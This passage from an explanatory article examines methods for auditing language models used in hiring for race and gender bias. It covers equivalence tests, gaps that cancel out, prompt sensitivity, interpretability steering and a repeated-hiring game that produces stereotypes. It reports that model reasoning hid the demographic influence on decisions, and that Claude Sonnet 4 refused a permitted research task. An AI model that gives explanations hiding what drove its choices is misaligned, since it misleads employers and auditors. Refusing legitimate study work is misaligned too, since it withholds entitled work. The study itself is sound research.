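Gao and colleagues also say that models favouring Black names tend to favour women, and suggest a common cause. Their published gaps offer little support for this. Across the thirteen models, the correlation between the race gap and the gender gap is about 0.3, but without GPT-3.5-turbo it is slightly below zero. Claude 3 Haiku has by far the largest gap in favour of women but almost no race gap. Llama-3.1-8B has the largest gap in favour of Black names and only a modest gender gap.

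### A share of tests is not a gap

Some audits report how often they found a significant difference instead of how large it was. The headline figure in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) is that screening favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of cases. This is the share of tests that found a significant difference in favour of those names. It does not mean that white applicants won 85% of the time or were 85% more likely to advance.

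Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a program can measure how similar two texts are. They used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, and put each résumé under many different names. For every job description they selected the 10% of résumés most similar to it. Then they ran a chi-square test, which checks whether the groups' shares among the selected résumés differ by more than chance would allow. Three models and nine occupations make 27 tests for race, and the 85.1% is the share of these tests that significantly favoured white names. Black names had the advantage in 8.6%. (The percentages can't all be simple counts, since 8.6% of 27 is 2.3 tests.)

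The share of tests that find a statistically significant gap depends heavily on the amount of data. With enough résumés, even tiny gaps become significant, and the share reaches 100%. If we count Gao and colleagues' results in the same way, without the Bonferroni correction, ten of fourteen models (71%) have a significant race gap, but none of those gaps is larger than about three points.

The tests also treated copies of a résumé as separate evidence. The smallest occupation had 20 résumés, each copied with 80 different names, so the 160 copies that passed the cut for a job could have come from as few as two original résumés. This is the same clustering problem, which tends to make differences look more statistically significant than they are.

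Even the direction of the result depended on the choice of names. In the main test, the white names were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, to reflect the difference in population. When Wilson and Caliskan used white names about as rare as the Black ones, the result reversed, with Black names having the advantage in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The study is still useful as an early warning about embedding models, but its 85% figure doesn't measure how many interviews an applicant would lose.

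### Not significant does not mean equal

GPT-5.4-mini had 871 discordant pairs that favoured white names and 904 that favoured Black ones. McNemar's statistic is about 0.6, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, and Gao and colleagues call the result null. But a non-significant result only means that the data are compatible with a gap of zero, and they may also be compatible with a harmful gap. An audit of 50 pairs will rarely find a significant gap, so a company that wanted a clean result could get one by testing very few pairs.

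To argue that a gap is negligible, the auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor first sets a margin, the largest gap they would treat as negligible, and then tests whether they can rule out a gap beyond it in each direction at the 5% level. In practice, they calculate a 90% confidence interval for the gap and check that it lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

For GPT-5.4-mini, the 90% interval runs from about −0.43 to +0.15 points. The model passes with a margin of half a point, even on the stricter 95% interval in the table. It fails with a margin of a quarter point, because the data are compatible with a preference for Black names of 0.3 or 0.4 points.

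The same calculation gives different results for the four models without a significant gap. Llama-3.3-70B also passes with a margin of half a point. Claude 3 Haiku fails because its 90% interval extends to −0.68, and GPT-oss-120b fails narrowly because its interval extends to about −0.53. A gap can also be statistically significant but within the margin. Gemma-4-31B almost certainly favours Black names, but its gap counts as negligible with a margin of one point.

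The margin has to be set by judgment, not by a statistical test. A margin of half a percentage point means that, out of every 1,000 applicants from each group, one group gets at most five fewer interviews than the other because of their names. That is about a quarter of the gap that Kline, Rose and Walters measured among large US employers. A small firm might reasonably accept that margin, while a vendor whose software screens millions of people might not. The auditor should fix the margin before seeing any results, because any null result would pass if the margin were wide enough.

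A narrow margin takes a lot of data. If the true gap is zero, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of passing is roughly

n = (2.9 × s / margin)²,

where s is again the standard deviation of the difference within a pair, now about the square root of the share of discordant pairs. With 7.4% discordant pairs, as for GPT-5.4-mini, a margin of half a point takes about 25,000 pairs, close to the number in Gao and colleagues' audit. A quarter of a point takes about 100,000.

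### Gaps that cancel

An average close to zero can also combine large gaps in opposite directions. The overall gap is a weighted average of the gaps in each type of job:

overall gap = w₁ × gap₁ + w₂ × gap₂ + …,

where each w is the share of the audit's pairs that come from that type of job. If a model costs women five points in construction and gives them five points in nursing, an audit with equal numbers of both jobs will report zero. A construction company that relied on this result would still be using a screener that penalizes women.

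*Automating inequality?*, a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, tested language models for gender bias in writing and screening résumés. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the applicant's gender randomly assigned in the prompt. Models then scored the résumés. The average gender gap in scores was close to zero, but women scored lower than men in some male-dominated occupations and higher in some female-dominated ones.

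The résumés differed too. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the intended gender 81% of the time. A model can therefore disadvantage women both when it writes their résumés and when it scores them. The experiment separated these two effects. A paired audit with identical résumés tests only the scoring.

Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, commented on the study in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). He reports that scores differed by about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations. That difference is small, but in occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a female applicant was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screen. He recommends auditing each occupation separately, because a system can look fair on average without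 being fair in any particular job.

Carrasco Farré also thinks that cancellation explains why earlier studies contradicted each other. It may explain some of the disagreement, but not all. In Rozado's audit, models that had to choose between a man and a woman leaned towards the woman in every one of 70 occupations, so there were no opposite gaps to cancel out. Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models didn't follow the gender make-up of occupations either. They favoured women's names for engineers, although only 15% of US engineers are women. An auditor therefore can't assume that the gap follows an occupation's gender make-up, or that it doesn't.

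Subgroup findings deserve some suspicion, since a researcher who divides the data in enough ways will find a pattern somewhere. The study's researchers registered their design in advance, apparently in Elass (2024), *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, which lists gender differences in the résumés and in screening rates as the main outcomes. The detailed analysis plan isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether it included the comparison between male- and female-dominated jobs. But that comparison is an obvious one, and a consistent relationship across 98 occupations is less likely to arise by chance than a gap in one.

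Detecting gaps that cancel out across occupations requires a larger audit than measuring the average gap. If Gao and colleagues had divided their 24,024 pairs among 98 occupations, each would have had about 245. At GPT-5.4-mini's rate of discordance, the margin of error for one occupation would be about ±3.4 points, which is larger than most of the gaps in their table. Auditors can use fewer pairs if they sort occupations into a few groups in advance, for example by the share of women who work in them, and test whether the gap differs between groups.

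Gaps can also cancel across combinations of race and gender. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* summarizes an experiment by An and colleagues (2025) in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications. If a model adds three points to Black women's scores and subtracts three from Black men's, an audit that pools men and women will report no race gap. The table above pools them. An auditor who varies both race and gender should report the race gap separately for men and women.

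### Decisions that flip in both directions

GPT-5.4-mini gave the two versions of a résumé different answers in 7.4% of pairs, compared with 5.8% for the clearly biased GPT-3.5-turbo. Changing the name was therefore more likely to change an applicant's result with GPT-5.4-mini, but the gap doesn't show this because the changes helped each group about equally often.

GPT-oss-120b is a more extreme case, with 11.7% of its pairs discordant even though it advanced only 13% of applicants. About 45% of the white-named applicants it advanced would have been rejected under the Black name in the same pair. The reverse was slightly more common, so the two nearly cancel and the gap is only −0.16 points.

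Some of these changes come from variation between identical runs rather than from the names. Gao and colleagues report no repeated runs that would measure this variation.

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) included such repeats in a study of résumé summaries. In many hiring systems, a model summarizes each application, and a person or another model then judges the summary. The researchers built 1,073 synthetic résumés and gave each one eight names, one for every combination of two genders and four racial groups. Four fairly small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote almost a million summaries. Each had three sentences of facts and a final sentence on how well the applicant suited the job.

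The facts and the average tone hardly changed with the name. The differences were in the final sentence, mostly in a small number of extreme cases, the "tails" of the title. In one example, Llama's output for a chief executive applicant listed "the ability to direct staff" when the résumé had an Asian woman's name, but "staff management" and "fiscal accountability" when the same résumé had a Black man's name. The second description sounds more like a record of having run something.

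Nghiem and colleagues then had two models score applicants from 1 to 10. For each set of eight names, they calculated how often changing the name would move the applicant across a pass mark. If the applicant passes under k of the eight names, then k(8 − k) of the 28 pairs of names contain one pass and one fail. For example, if the applicant passes under six names, 12 of the 28 pairs contain one of each.

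| Scoring model | What it read | Pairs of names that disagree at a pass mark of 6 | Sets of names with scores at least 2 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 5.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Final sentence only | 8.8% | 14.0% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 2.9% | 8.1% |
| Gemma | Final sentence only | 10.2% | 20.6% |

Some groups consistently did better than others when the models scored the résumés directly. When GPT-4o-mini was given only the final sentence of Gemma's summaries, the differences between groups disappeared, but the individual scores became less stable. Someone auditing only group averages would have concluded that the summaries removed the bias.

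Whether the remaining instability should count as bias is less clear. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name greatly changed the final sentence, repeating the prompt with the same name also produced a large change. The percentages in the table include this noise, so they overstate the effect of names. Nghiem and colleagues argue that arbitrary decisions can still wrong the people they exclude, even if no group loses overall. They suggest running every application twice under its real name and sending it to a person if the two results differ substantially. This would catch roughly three-quarters of the risky cases without anyone having to know the applicant's race or gender.

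Groups can also differ in the tails while their averages are equal. Suppose two groups have the same average score, but one group's scores are spread 10% more widely. If the employer interviews only people above a cut-off that 2% of the narrower group passes, about 3.1% of the wider group will pass it. An audit that compares only average scores will find no gap. Auditors who use scores should therefore also compare selection rates at the employer's cut-off.

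### A null that depends on the prompt

Gao and colleagues' prompt contained the employer's name, the job title, the location, the posting date and the applicant's profile, but nothing about the job's duties or the kind of person the employer wanted. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) investigated what happens when a prompt contains more of the detail an employer might add.

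The researchers started from earlier tests in which a simple instruction not to discriminate had nearly eliminated bias. For the résumé test, they used 111 real résumés from information technology and changed the names to signal race and gender. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, and the main results are averages over all four. They then added the name and location of Meta, General Motors or Palantir, along with a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. Some versions also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

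The gaps were about two points or less with the short prompts. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then among the leading commercial models, developed race gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest average gap in the study was 12 points, and it reached 15 with particular anti-bias instructions.

The effect was hard to predict. When the commercial models had to write out their reasoning before answering, the gap in the Meta version disappeared. It returned when the prompt also asked for the top 10%. (Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under that rule, so the researchers substituted the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

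Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was causing the gaps. They removed it and tested the commercial models again, but gaps of similar size remained.

Removing names didn't eliminate the bias either. In another test, Karvonen and Marks anonymized the résumés and added one line about membership of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly white. The open models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that the colleges differ in more than race, although they chose institutions of similar standing in the same two cities.

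Their best evidence that race was responsible comes from inside the models. They compared a model's average internal activity on texts about Black people and on texts about white people, using a separate set of invented scenarios. The difference gave them a direction, u, that corresponds to race. While the model screened résumés, they moved its internal state v to the midpoint β between the two groups along that direction:

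v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − β)u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along u. They did the same for gender. This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, including the one with colleges. If the models had favoured Howard over Georgetown only for its courses or its reputation, removing a signal learned from unrelated texts about race should have made much less difference. The method requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers could use it only on open models. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

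Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it in conditions where the decisions showed a significant gap, but found no mention of race or gender as a reason. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which has a built-in reasoning mode, in a setting where Black and female applicants had interview rates 10 to 11 points higher. Its decision changed with the applicant's group on 63 résumés, but its reasoning never mentioned that influence. An employer who checks a sample of explanations for discrimination may find only plausible remarks about experience and skills.

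The main weakness of the study is that its realistic prompts usually left out a detailed job description, as Karvonen and Marks concede. Almost every real screening has one. A model given a company's culture but not the duties of the job has little basis for deciding who is suitable, and may give more weight to other information in the prompt. They also cite An and colleagues' experiment, which included job descriptions and found race and gender gaps of only one to two points. The two studies differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show that a job description would have closed the gap, but it is a reason not to expect a 12-point gap in practice. Every prompt in the main results also contained an anti-bias instruction, so those results can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the company details.

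The study does show that a null result under one prompt may not carry over to another. An auditor can test this by running the same pairs through a bare prompt and through the employer's full prompt, including the job description. For each pair, the auditor subtracts the difference between the two names under the bare prompt from the difference under the full prompt. The average of these results shows how much the added text changed the gap, and the clustering methods described above give the margin of error for that average. Gao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini with a single short prompt, so their narrow interval around zero applies only to that prompt.

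## How to build an audit with equal odds of success

The audits described so far treat every application as a separate query. An employer could instead give a model the outcomes of its earlier hires to use in later decisions. The model might then develop a preference that it didn't have at the start, and a paired-résumé audit of single decisions would miss it. An equal-odds audit can detect it because the model is given the outcome of every hire it makes during the audit.

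### The game, round by round

In the prompt that Wu and colleagues use, the fictional city is Toma City, a town of about 100,000 people, and the four invented groups (Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki) come from four ancestral villages. The mayor wants to fill 20 kinds of job. They fall into four classes, according to how competent and how warm (or trustworthy) people expect someone in that job to be:

| | Warmer | Less warm |
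|---|---|---|
| **More competent** | doctor, psychiatrist, veterinarian, teacher, professor | lawyer, financial advisor, manager, banker, politician |
| **Less competent** | childcare aide, receptionist, rehabilitation counselor, waiter, homemaker | janitor, custodian, garbage collector, dishwasher, cashier |

The prompt lists all the jobs and gives the model the goal of making as many good hires as possible over the 40 rounds. Each round's message states only what the vacancy is and that one new person from each village has applied. The model names the village whose applicant it recommends. The program then draws the result at random, with the same 90% chance of success for every village and job, and reports 1 point for a success or 0 for a failure. This exchange stays in the conversation for all later rounds.

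The model gets no information about how the three rejected applicants would have done. In *AI招聘最隐蔽的偏见* ("The most hidden bias in AI hiring"), the Chinese columnist 快刀青衣 (2026) retells the paper's illustration of how the first rounds can go. The model hires an Aima as a teacher, who fails. It infers that Aimas may be better suited to manual work and hires one as a garbage collector. That hire succeeds, and the model treats that inference as confirmed. When a doctor's job comes up, it picks a Reku.

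The game comes from research on people. In *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (2025), Bai, Griffiths and Fiske chose its features to remove the usual explanations for stereotypes. Players have no existing stereotypes about the invented villages and don't belong to any of them, so they have no group of their own to favour. Every village has an applicant for every vacancy, so no group is rarer or harder to find. The equal odds rule out real differences in ability. The game is also short and simple, which makes overloaded memory an unlikely cause, though this precaution matters less for a model that has all the earlier rounds in its prompt.

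Feedback is still selective, because players see results only for the people they hire. Players also have to generalize, because twenty jobs and four villages make 80 combinations, and a player with 40 hires can try at most half of them.

Two details of the prompt may encourage stratification, the concentration of different groups in different classes of job. The prompt includes the remark that "jobs may require different kinds of skills", and it lists the jobs in four sets of five that match the four classes. A model given four sets of jobs and four villages may pair them up. An auditor who adapts the game could shuffle the list and drop the remark about skills in some runs, to see how much the result depends on these details.

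### The experiments on people

The first version of Toma City had no jobs. Bai et al. (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes*, asked players to start a small business there and, in each of 40 rounds, choose one person to help them. Every helper had a 90% chance of earning the player a point, worth one cent.

They first simulated the game with a strategy called Thompson sampling, which works well for this kind of problem. After S successes and F failures with a group, the simulated player's average estimate of that group's success rate is

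(S + 1) / (S + F + 2).

A group the player has never tried therefore starts with an estimated success rate of 1/2. One success raises the estimate to 2/3, and two raise it to 3/4. In each round, the simulated player draws a plausible success rate for every group, based on that group's results so far, and picks the group with the highest draw. The player still sometimes picks groups whose success rates are uncertain, but less often as evidence for a favourite builds up. When nine out of ten choices succeed, the first group it tries will usually look better than the untried ones. The player then has little reason to try the others and find out that they are just as good.

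Real players behaved similarly. Those who chose their own helpers picked their favourite group 22 times on average, and the others 10, 7 and 5 times. (These averages add up to 44 rather than 40, so they can't all cover every player.) Afterwards, the players estimated how many times out of 100 each group would help them. Their average answers were 86, 67, 57 and 42. The correct answer was 90 for every group.

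Sorting four noisy estimates from highest to lowest would produce some of that spread by itself. The experiment therefore included a comparison condition, in which a program picked the helpers and every player met each group ten times. The spread there was much smaller, with estimates of 93, 88, 83 and 76.

In a second experiment with 2,005 people, some players only watched another player's choices and results, in the original order. Their estimates were at least as uneven as those of people who had chosen for themselves, so the lopsided record was enough to produce the false impression. An auditor could test models the same way by giving one model the record of another model's hires and asking it to fill the next vacancy. If it continued the pattern, the record would be responsible, rather than something peculiar to the model that made the first choices.

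Bai, Griffiths and Fiske added the 20 jobs and recruited 1,310 people. In this version, a player can have a different favourite group for each class of job. One participant mostly hired Aimas for jobs like doctor, Tufas for jobs like lawyer, Wekis for jobs like childcare aide and Rekus for jobs like janitor. That person later rated Aimas as warm and competent, and Rekus as neither. Players also applied their impressions to jobs they had no evidence about. After learning that Rekus made good custodians, they hired them as cashiers and dishwashers. In the comparison condition, where people watched the mayor hire at random, hires were spread more evenly and the ratings differed less. Bai and colleagues stress that individuals varied a lot, and many had no pattern as clear as that participant's.

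### Three measures

Wu and colleagues' main measure is the stratification index (SI). It starts from the distribution of each group's hires over the four classes of job. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of, say, the Tufa hires that went to each class, the entropy of that distribution is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄),

where a share of zero adds nothing. Entropy is highest, at 2 bits, when the hires are spread evenly, and it is 0 when they are all in one class. The index is the difference between the maximum and the actual entropy, averaged over the groups and then over all runs of the game:

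SI = average of (2 − H).

Suppose a model hires ten Tufas, seven for jobs like janitor and one for each of the other three classes of job. The shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The largest share contributes 0.7 × 0.515 = 0.36 bits to the entropy, and each of the others contributes 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.33 bits, so the entropy is about 1.36 bits. The Tufas' contribution to the index is 2 − 1.36 = 0.64.

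Wu and colleagues prove that when the four classes come up equally often, the index equals the mutual information between group and class, which is how many bits someone would learn about a worker's class of job from knowing the worker's village. An index of 0 means they would learn nothing about the class, and an index of 2 means they would learn it exactly. The proof weights each group by its share of the hires, and an auditor should do the same. Otherwise a group with a single hire, whose entropy is always 0, would count as much as a group with 20.

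The index does not measure whether a model excludes a group from all jobs. A model that hired only Tufas for every job would score 0, because knowing that a worker is a Tufa would reveal nothing about which job they hold, even though the model would have rejected three-quarters of the applicants. The index should therefore always be reported with each group's share of all hires.

Between-group divergence (BGD) measures how much the groups' distributions differ from one another. Two groups can both be concentrated in a few jobs without being in different ones, and the stratification index for each would be the same either way. BGD compares every pair of groups using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

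JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2.

This divergence is the entropy of the two groups' combined distribution minus the average of their separate entropies. If Tufas and Aimas both have the 7-1-1-1 split with the same class in first place, the divergence is 0. If Aimas are concentrated in a different class, with a 1-7-1-1 split, the combined shares are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The combined entropy is then 1.722, and the divergence is 1.722 − 1.357 ≈ 0.37. Two groups that share no class have a divergence of 1.

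Anyone comparing their results with Wu and colleagues' should check whether their own code computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence or its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance (0.60 in this example). Wu and colleagues' formula contains the divergence, but their appendix describes the distance. Their published figures are probably distances, because they give 0.29 for random assignment, while the divergence averages only about 0.13 for two groups with ten random hires each.

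The remaining measure, the group assignment stochasticity index (GASI), applies the same comparison to one group's job distribution in two runs. If Tufas end up as janitors every time, their distribution barely changes and the index is low, which suggests that the model associated Tufas with such jobs from the beginning. If they become janitors in one run and doctors in the next, the index is high, which suggests that the early results of each run decided where they ended up. With complete segregation and a new random arrangement in every run, a group would land in the same class in a quarter of all pairs of runs, and the index would be 0.75.

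A low value doesn't always mean that an association predates the game. A model that hired at random would score about 0.3, because its small differences between runs would be noise. The auditor therefore has to read this index together with the stratification index. Strong stratification that hardly varies between runs suggests that the associations existed before the game began.

All three measures describe hiring choices, not beliefs, although Yildirim (2026), in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, follows Wu and colleagues in calling the result a new bias or stereotype. People in the original experiment also rated the groups afterwards, but the figures for models in the next part come only from the models' hiring choices.

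### Why random hiring doesn't score zero

A consultant who picked applicants by lottery would still score about 0.25 on the stratification index because the number of hires is small. Ten people can't be divided equally among four classes, so even the most balanced split, 3-3-2-2, scores 0.03. Random splits are usually less balanced. The most common, 4-3-2-1, scores 0.15, and 5-3-1-1 scores 0.31. If ten hires each have an equal chance of falling into any class, their average entropy is 1.75 bits instead of 2, which gives an index of 0.25. Wu and colleagues report the same figure for fair random assignment, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.29.

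For other designs, a rough formula for the chance level is

(k − 1) / (2n × 0.693),

where k is the number of job classes and n the number of hires per group. With four classes and ten hires, this gives 0.22, slightly too low. With 20 hires per group it gives 0.11, and with 100 it gives 0.02. An index of 0.2 would therefore be unremarkable in a game of 40 rounds but clear evidence of stratification in a game of 400. An auditor who changes the length of the game should simulate a random consultant a few thousand times and use that result as the baseline.

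The unit of analysis is the whole run, because the 40 hires in a run are not independent. Each choice depends on the results of earlier ones. Wu and colleagues played 30 runs for every combination of model and prompt, with the jobs in a new order each time. Judging by the intervals they report, the standard deviation of the index between runs was about 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.46 for Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. At the higher figure, an auditor would need about 80 runs to estimate a model's average index to within 0.1.

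### How people and models scored

Wu and colleagues compared the models with 200 people who had played the standard game in Bai and colleagues' research. The people scored 0.84 on the stratification index (95% interval 0.79 to 0.89). Seven leading models from 2024 and 2025 averaged 1.39. According to 快刀青衣, the version of the paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2026 has the same averages.

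Most models played under both a direct prompt, where they gave only an answer, and a chain-of-thought prompt, where they wrote out their reasoning first. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning first by default.

| Player | Stratification index | Variation between runs (GASI) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B, chain of thought | 0.89 | 0.50 |
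| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, direct | 1.79 | 0.30 |
| o3 | 1.83 | 0.48 |
| Average of the leading models | 1.39 | 0.52 |

BGD gave a similar picture: 0.56 for people, 0.69 for the models on average and 0.80 for o3.

Tech Brew writes that the models scored 65% higher than people. The arithmetic is correct, but it measures both scores from zero, and even a lottery would score 0.25 by chance. People scored 0.59 above that level and the models 1.14 above it, almost twice as much.

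In each model family, newer and larger models stratified significantly more than their predecessors. Models that did better on BBQ, a test of whether models rely on social stereotypes when they answer questions, stratified more in Toma City. Wu and colleagues suggest that stronger models draw more precise conclusions from earlier results and so stop experimenting sooner. According to Tech Brew, a co-author told MIT Technology Review that generalizing from limited data is much of what the models "are optimized for".

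That explanation is plausible, but a low score for an old model isn't necessarily a good sign. With direct prompts, Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times Claude 3 Haiku's, so Haiku's was below 0.23, about what a lottery would produce. A model could score that low by spreading its hires fairly, answering at random, or hiring the same village for every job.

The result holds without the hiring story or the points. The model assigned refugees to Canadian cities in four regions in one variation, and conscripts to numbered military camps in four branches in another. With no points system in either, the average indexes were still 1.13 and 1.26. For the refugees, Wu and colleagues used the names of four real but very small peoples of Siberia and the Caucasus, about whom a model is unlikely to have learned stereotypes. In the hiring game, they also gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash a tool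 for making the assignments, with a standard prompt for AI agents, and measured indexes of 1.11 and 1.42.

### Whether the models started out neutral

To call the bias new, Wu and colleagues had to show that the models didn't already associate the village names with certain jobs. They asked five models to fill a single vacancy, with no earlier rounds in the prompt, and repeated this 20 times for each of the 20 jobs. They pooled the 400 answers for each model and prompt and calculated a stratification index. The indices ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, all below the random baseline of 0.25, so they concluded that the models began without any such associations.

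The comparison is wrong because 0.25 is the chance level for 40 hires, and the level for 400 is about 0.02. Against that level, four of the five models had noticeable associations when they answered directly: Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.23, Qwen 0.19, Llama 4 Maverick 0.14 and GPT-4o 0.10. Some of this may come from models that always gave the same arbitrary answer for a particular job, without a preference tied to the job's class. That would still be a preference that existed before the first hire. The test also couldn't detect a model that favoured one village for every job, which would score 0.

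These associations are weak compared with the stratification that followed, but feedback can amplify a weak preference. A model that slightly favours Tufas for medical jobs will hire one first, and nine times out of ten the hire will succeed and seem to confirm the choice. In simulations for their 2022 study, Bai et al. found that players who started with a bias towards one group settled on it faster.

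Claude Sonnet 4 with direct prompts seems to be an example. It had the strongest initial associations, the highest stratification of any model apart from o3, and the least variation between runs, at 0.30. Wu and colleagues also ran the game with white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and with jobs stereotypically linked to each group, such as software engineer for Asian applicants. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash stratified strongly in that version too, with indexes from 1.21 to 1.52, but the variation between runs was only 0.14 to 0.30. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were mostly reproducing existing stereotypes. By the same standard, much of Claude's pattern with the invented villages reflected its initial associations.

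The original interpretation fits the other models better. Their variation between runs was 0.45 to 0.60, similar to or higher than the figure for people, so the same village ended up in different jobs in different runs. Claude also reached 0.61 when it reasoned before answering. An auditor who wants to be sure can change the villages' names and their order in the prompt in every run, so that a preference for a certain name or position no longer favours the same group each time.

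### Attempts to reduce stratification

Bai and colleagues had already tried three changes on 807 people. They paid a bonus for hiring groups that the player had rarely hired, lowered the odds of success, or made two of the four groups unavailable most of the time. All three changes led players to spread their hires more evenly and, to a lesser extent, to rate the groups more similarly. Wu and colleagues adapted the bonus and the lower odds for models and added several changes of their own.

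*Reasoning and randomness.* Chain-of-thought prompts lowered the index for most models, but often not significantly. Only Qwen's index fell to the human range. Raising the temperature to 1.5, to make answers more random, had no significant effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick. Qwen's index fell to 0.91 (p = 0.04), a drop that would not be significant after correcting for four tests. A higher temperature makes little difference once the model strongly prefers one group. When the models had to write out their reasoning at that temperature, their answers turned into gibberish after seven to ten rounds.

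*Lower odds.* When every hire had only a 10% chance of success, the models stratified less, because early failures gave them a reason to try other groups. Under the formula for estimates in the 2022 game, one failure lowers a group's estimate from 1/2 to 1/3, below that of the groups the player hasn't tried. At odds of 0.9, the first attempt usually succeeds, so the player usually has no such reason to switch. The effect of lowering the odds varied by model and prompt. Llama 4 Maverick still scored 1.23 with direct prompts but only 0.31 with chain of thought, and only two combinations of model and prompt fell below the random baseline. One of them used GPT-4o, which stratified again when each job had its own, more realistic odds.

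*More information about applicants.* In the basic game, the village is the only information a model has about an applicant, so it can't attribute a success or failure to anything else. Wu and colleagues added details about applicants to the refugee version, assigning them at random so that they had no bearing on success. The table shows the average drop in the stratification index.

| Details added | Drop in the index |
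|---|---|
| Age | 0.43 |
| Education | 0.59 |
| Age and education | 0.70 |
| Hair colour | 0.25 |
| Tattoo shape | 0.44 |
| Hair colour and tattoo shape | 0.42 |

With age and education included, most models came close to random assignment between ethnic groups, but Gemini and Claude still scored around 0.7. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the index measures only sorting by ethnicity. A model that stopped sorting refugees by ethnicity could have started sorting them by age or education, which the outcomes justified no better. An auditor who adds such details should also calculate the index for each of them. Real résumés contain far more information than these profiles, so the high scores in the basic game are a poor guide to how strongly a model would stratify real applicants.

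*Instructions.* Wu and colleagues tried three appeals to fairness: adding "Try to be fair in your decisions" to the prompt, telling the model in its system prompt that it values equality and fairness, and describing Toma City as a town that values diversity. Each helped some models, but none worked reliably. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to play when given the system prompt about its values.

*A diversity bonus.* The most effective change was to make variety part of the goal. The mayor now pays an extra

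1 / (1 + m)

points for each hire, where m is the number of people from the same village whom the model has already hired for that class of job. The first Weki in a class earns a whole extra point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point. Suppose that a model has hired three Tufas as doctors or teachers and no Wekis. Another Tufa would bring a bonus of 0.25 and the first Weki a bonus of 1. Even if the model thought that the Weki had only a 50% chance of success and the Tufa a 90% chance, the Weki would be worth more, 1.5 points against 1.15.

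Over a whole game with ten vacancies in each class, the diversity bonus would be about 11.7 points for a completely segregated city and about 26.7 for an evenly mixed one. Successful hires bring in 36 points on average in both cases. Almost every combination of model and prompt responded to the bonus by spreading hires more evenly than a lottery would, and more evenly than people who had the same bonus, but Gemini kept stratifying.

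This intervention differs from the others because it rewards the model for almost exactly what the index measures. The low scores show that the models can follow an explicit incentive, but not that they had stopped drawing conclusions about the villages from a few random results. In the calculation above, a model that underrates Wekis still hires one. An auditor could test this by removing the bonus after 40 rounds and letting the game continue. If hiring diverged by village again, the bonus would have changed the model's hiring without changing the preference behind it. The bonus would also lead an employer to make fewer successful hires if some groups really were better at some jobs, a possibility that the equal odds rule out by design.

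## The objection that equal odds are an unrealistic baseline

Real groups of applicants may differ in schooling or training, and a model that learns from its hires might correctly detect those differences. When the study by Wu and colleagues circulated online in September 2026, one reader objected that bias should mean an offset "from what the ground truth justifies", not from equality. If the researchers had made the odds unequal, the reader argued, an unbiased analyst would try to find out by how much. Another reader replied that the odds in the game were equal, so any difference in hiring had to be bias or statistical noise.

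The objector defines bias as a mismatch between the model's estimates and the ground truth. In Toma City, the true success rate is 90% for every village and every job, so a model that gives Tufas a 95% chance of succeeding as doctors and Wekis 60% is wrong by the objector's own standard. Because the odds are equal by design, any belief that the villages differ in their chances of success is false. The objection can only challenge what this result implies for places where the groups do differ.

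This reply is incomplete, because a hiring pattern can be neither noise nor the result of a false belief. Noise is easy to rule out, since the leading models averaged 1.39 on the stratification index and choosing at random scores 0.25. But the model has to name a village in every round, and one that rated all four equally could still habitually name Tufas for medical jobs and Wekis for cleaning jobs. Its index would be close to the maximum of 2 even though all its estimates were correct. A model could also reach a false conclusion because the few results it saw were misleading, even if its reasoning was sound.

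### Why sorting costs the mayor nothing

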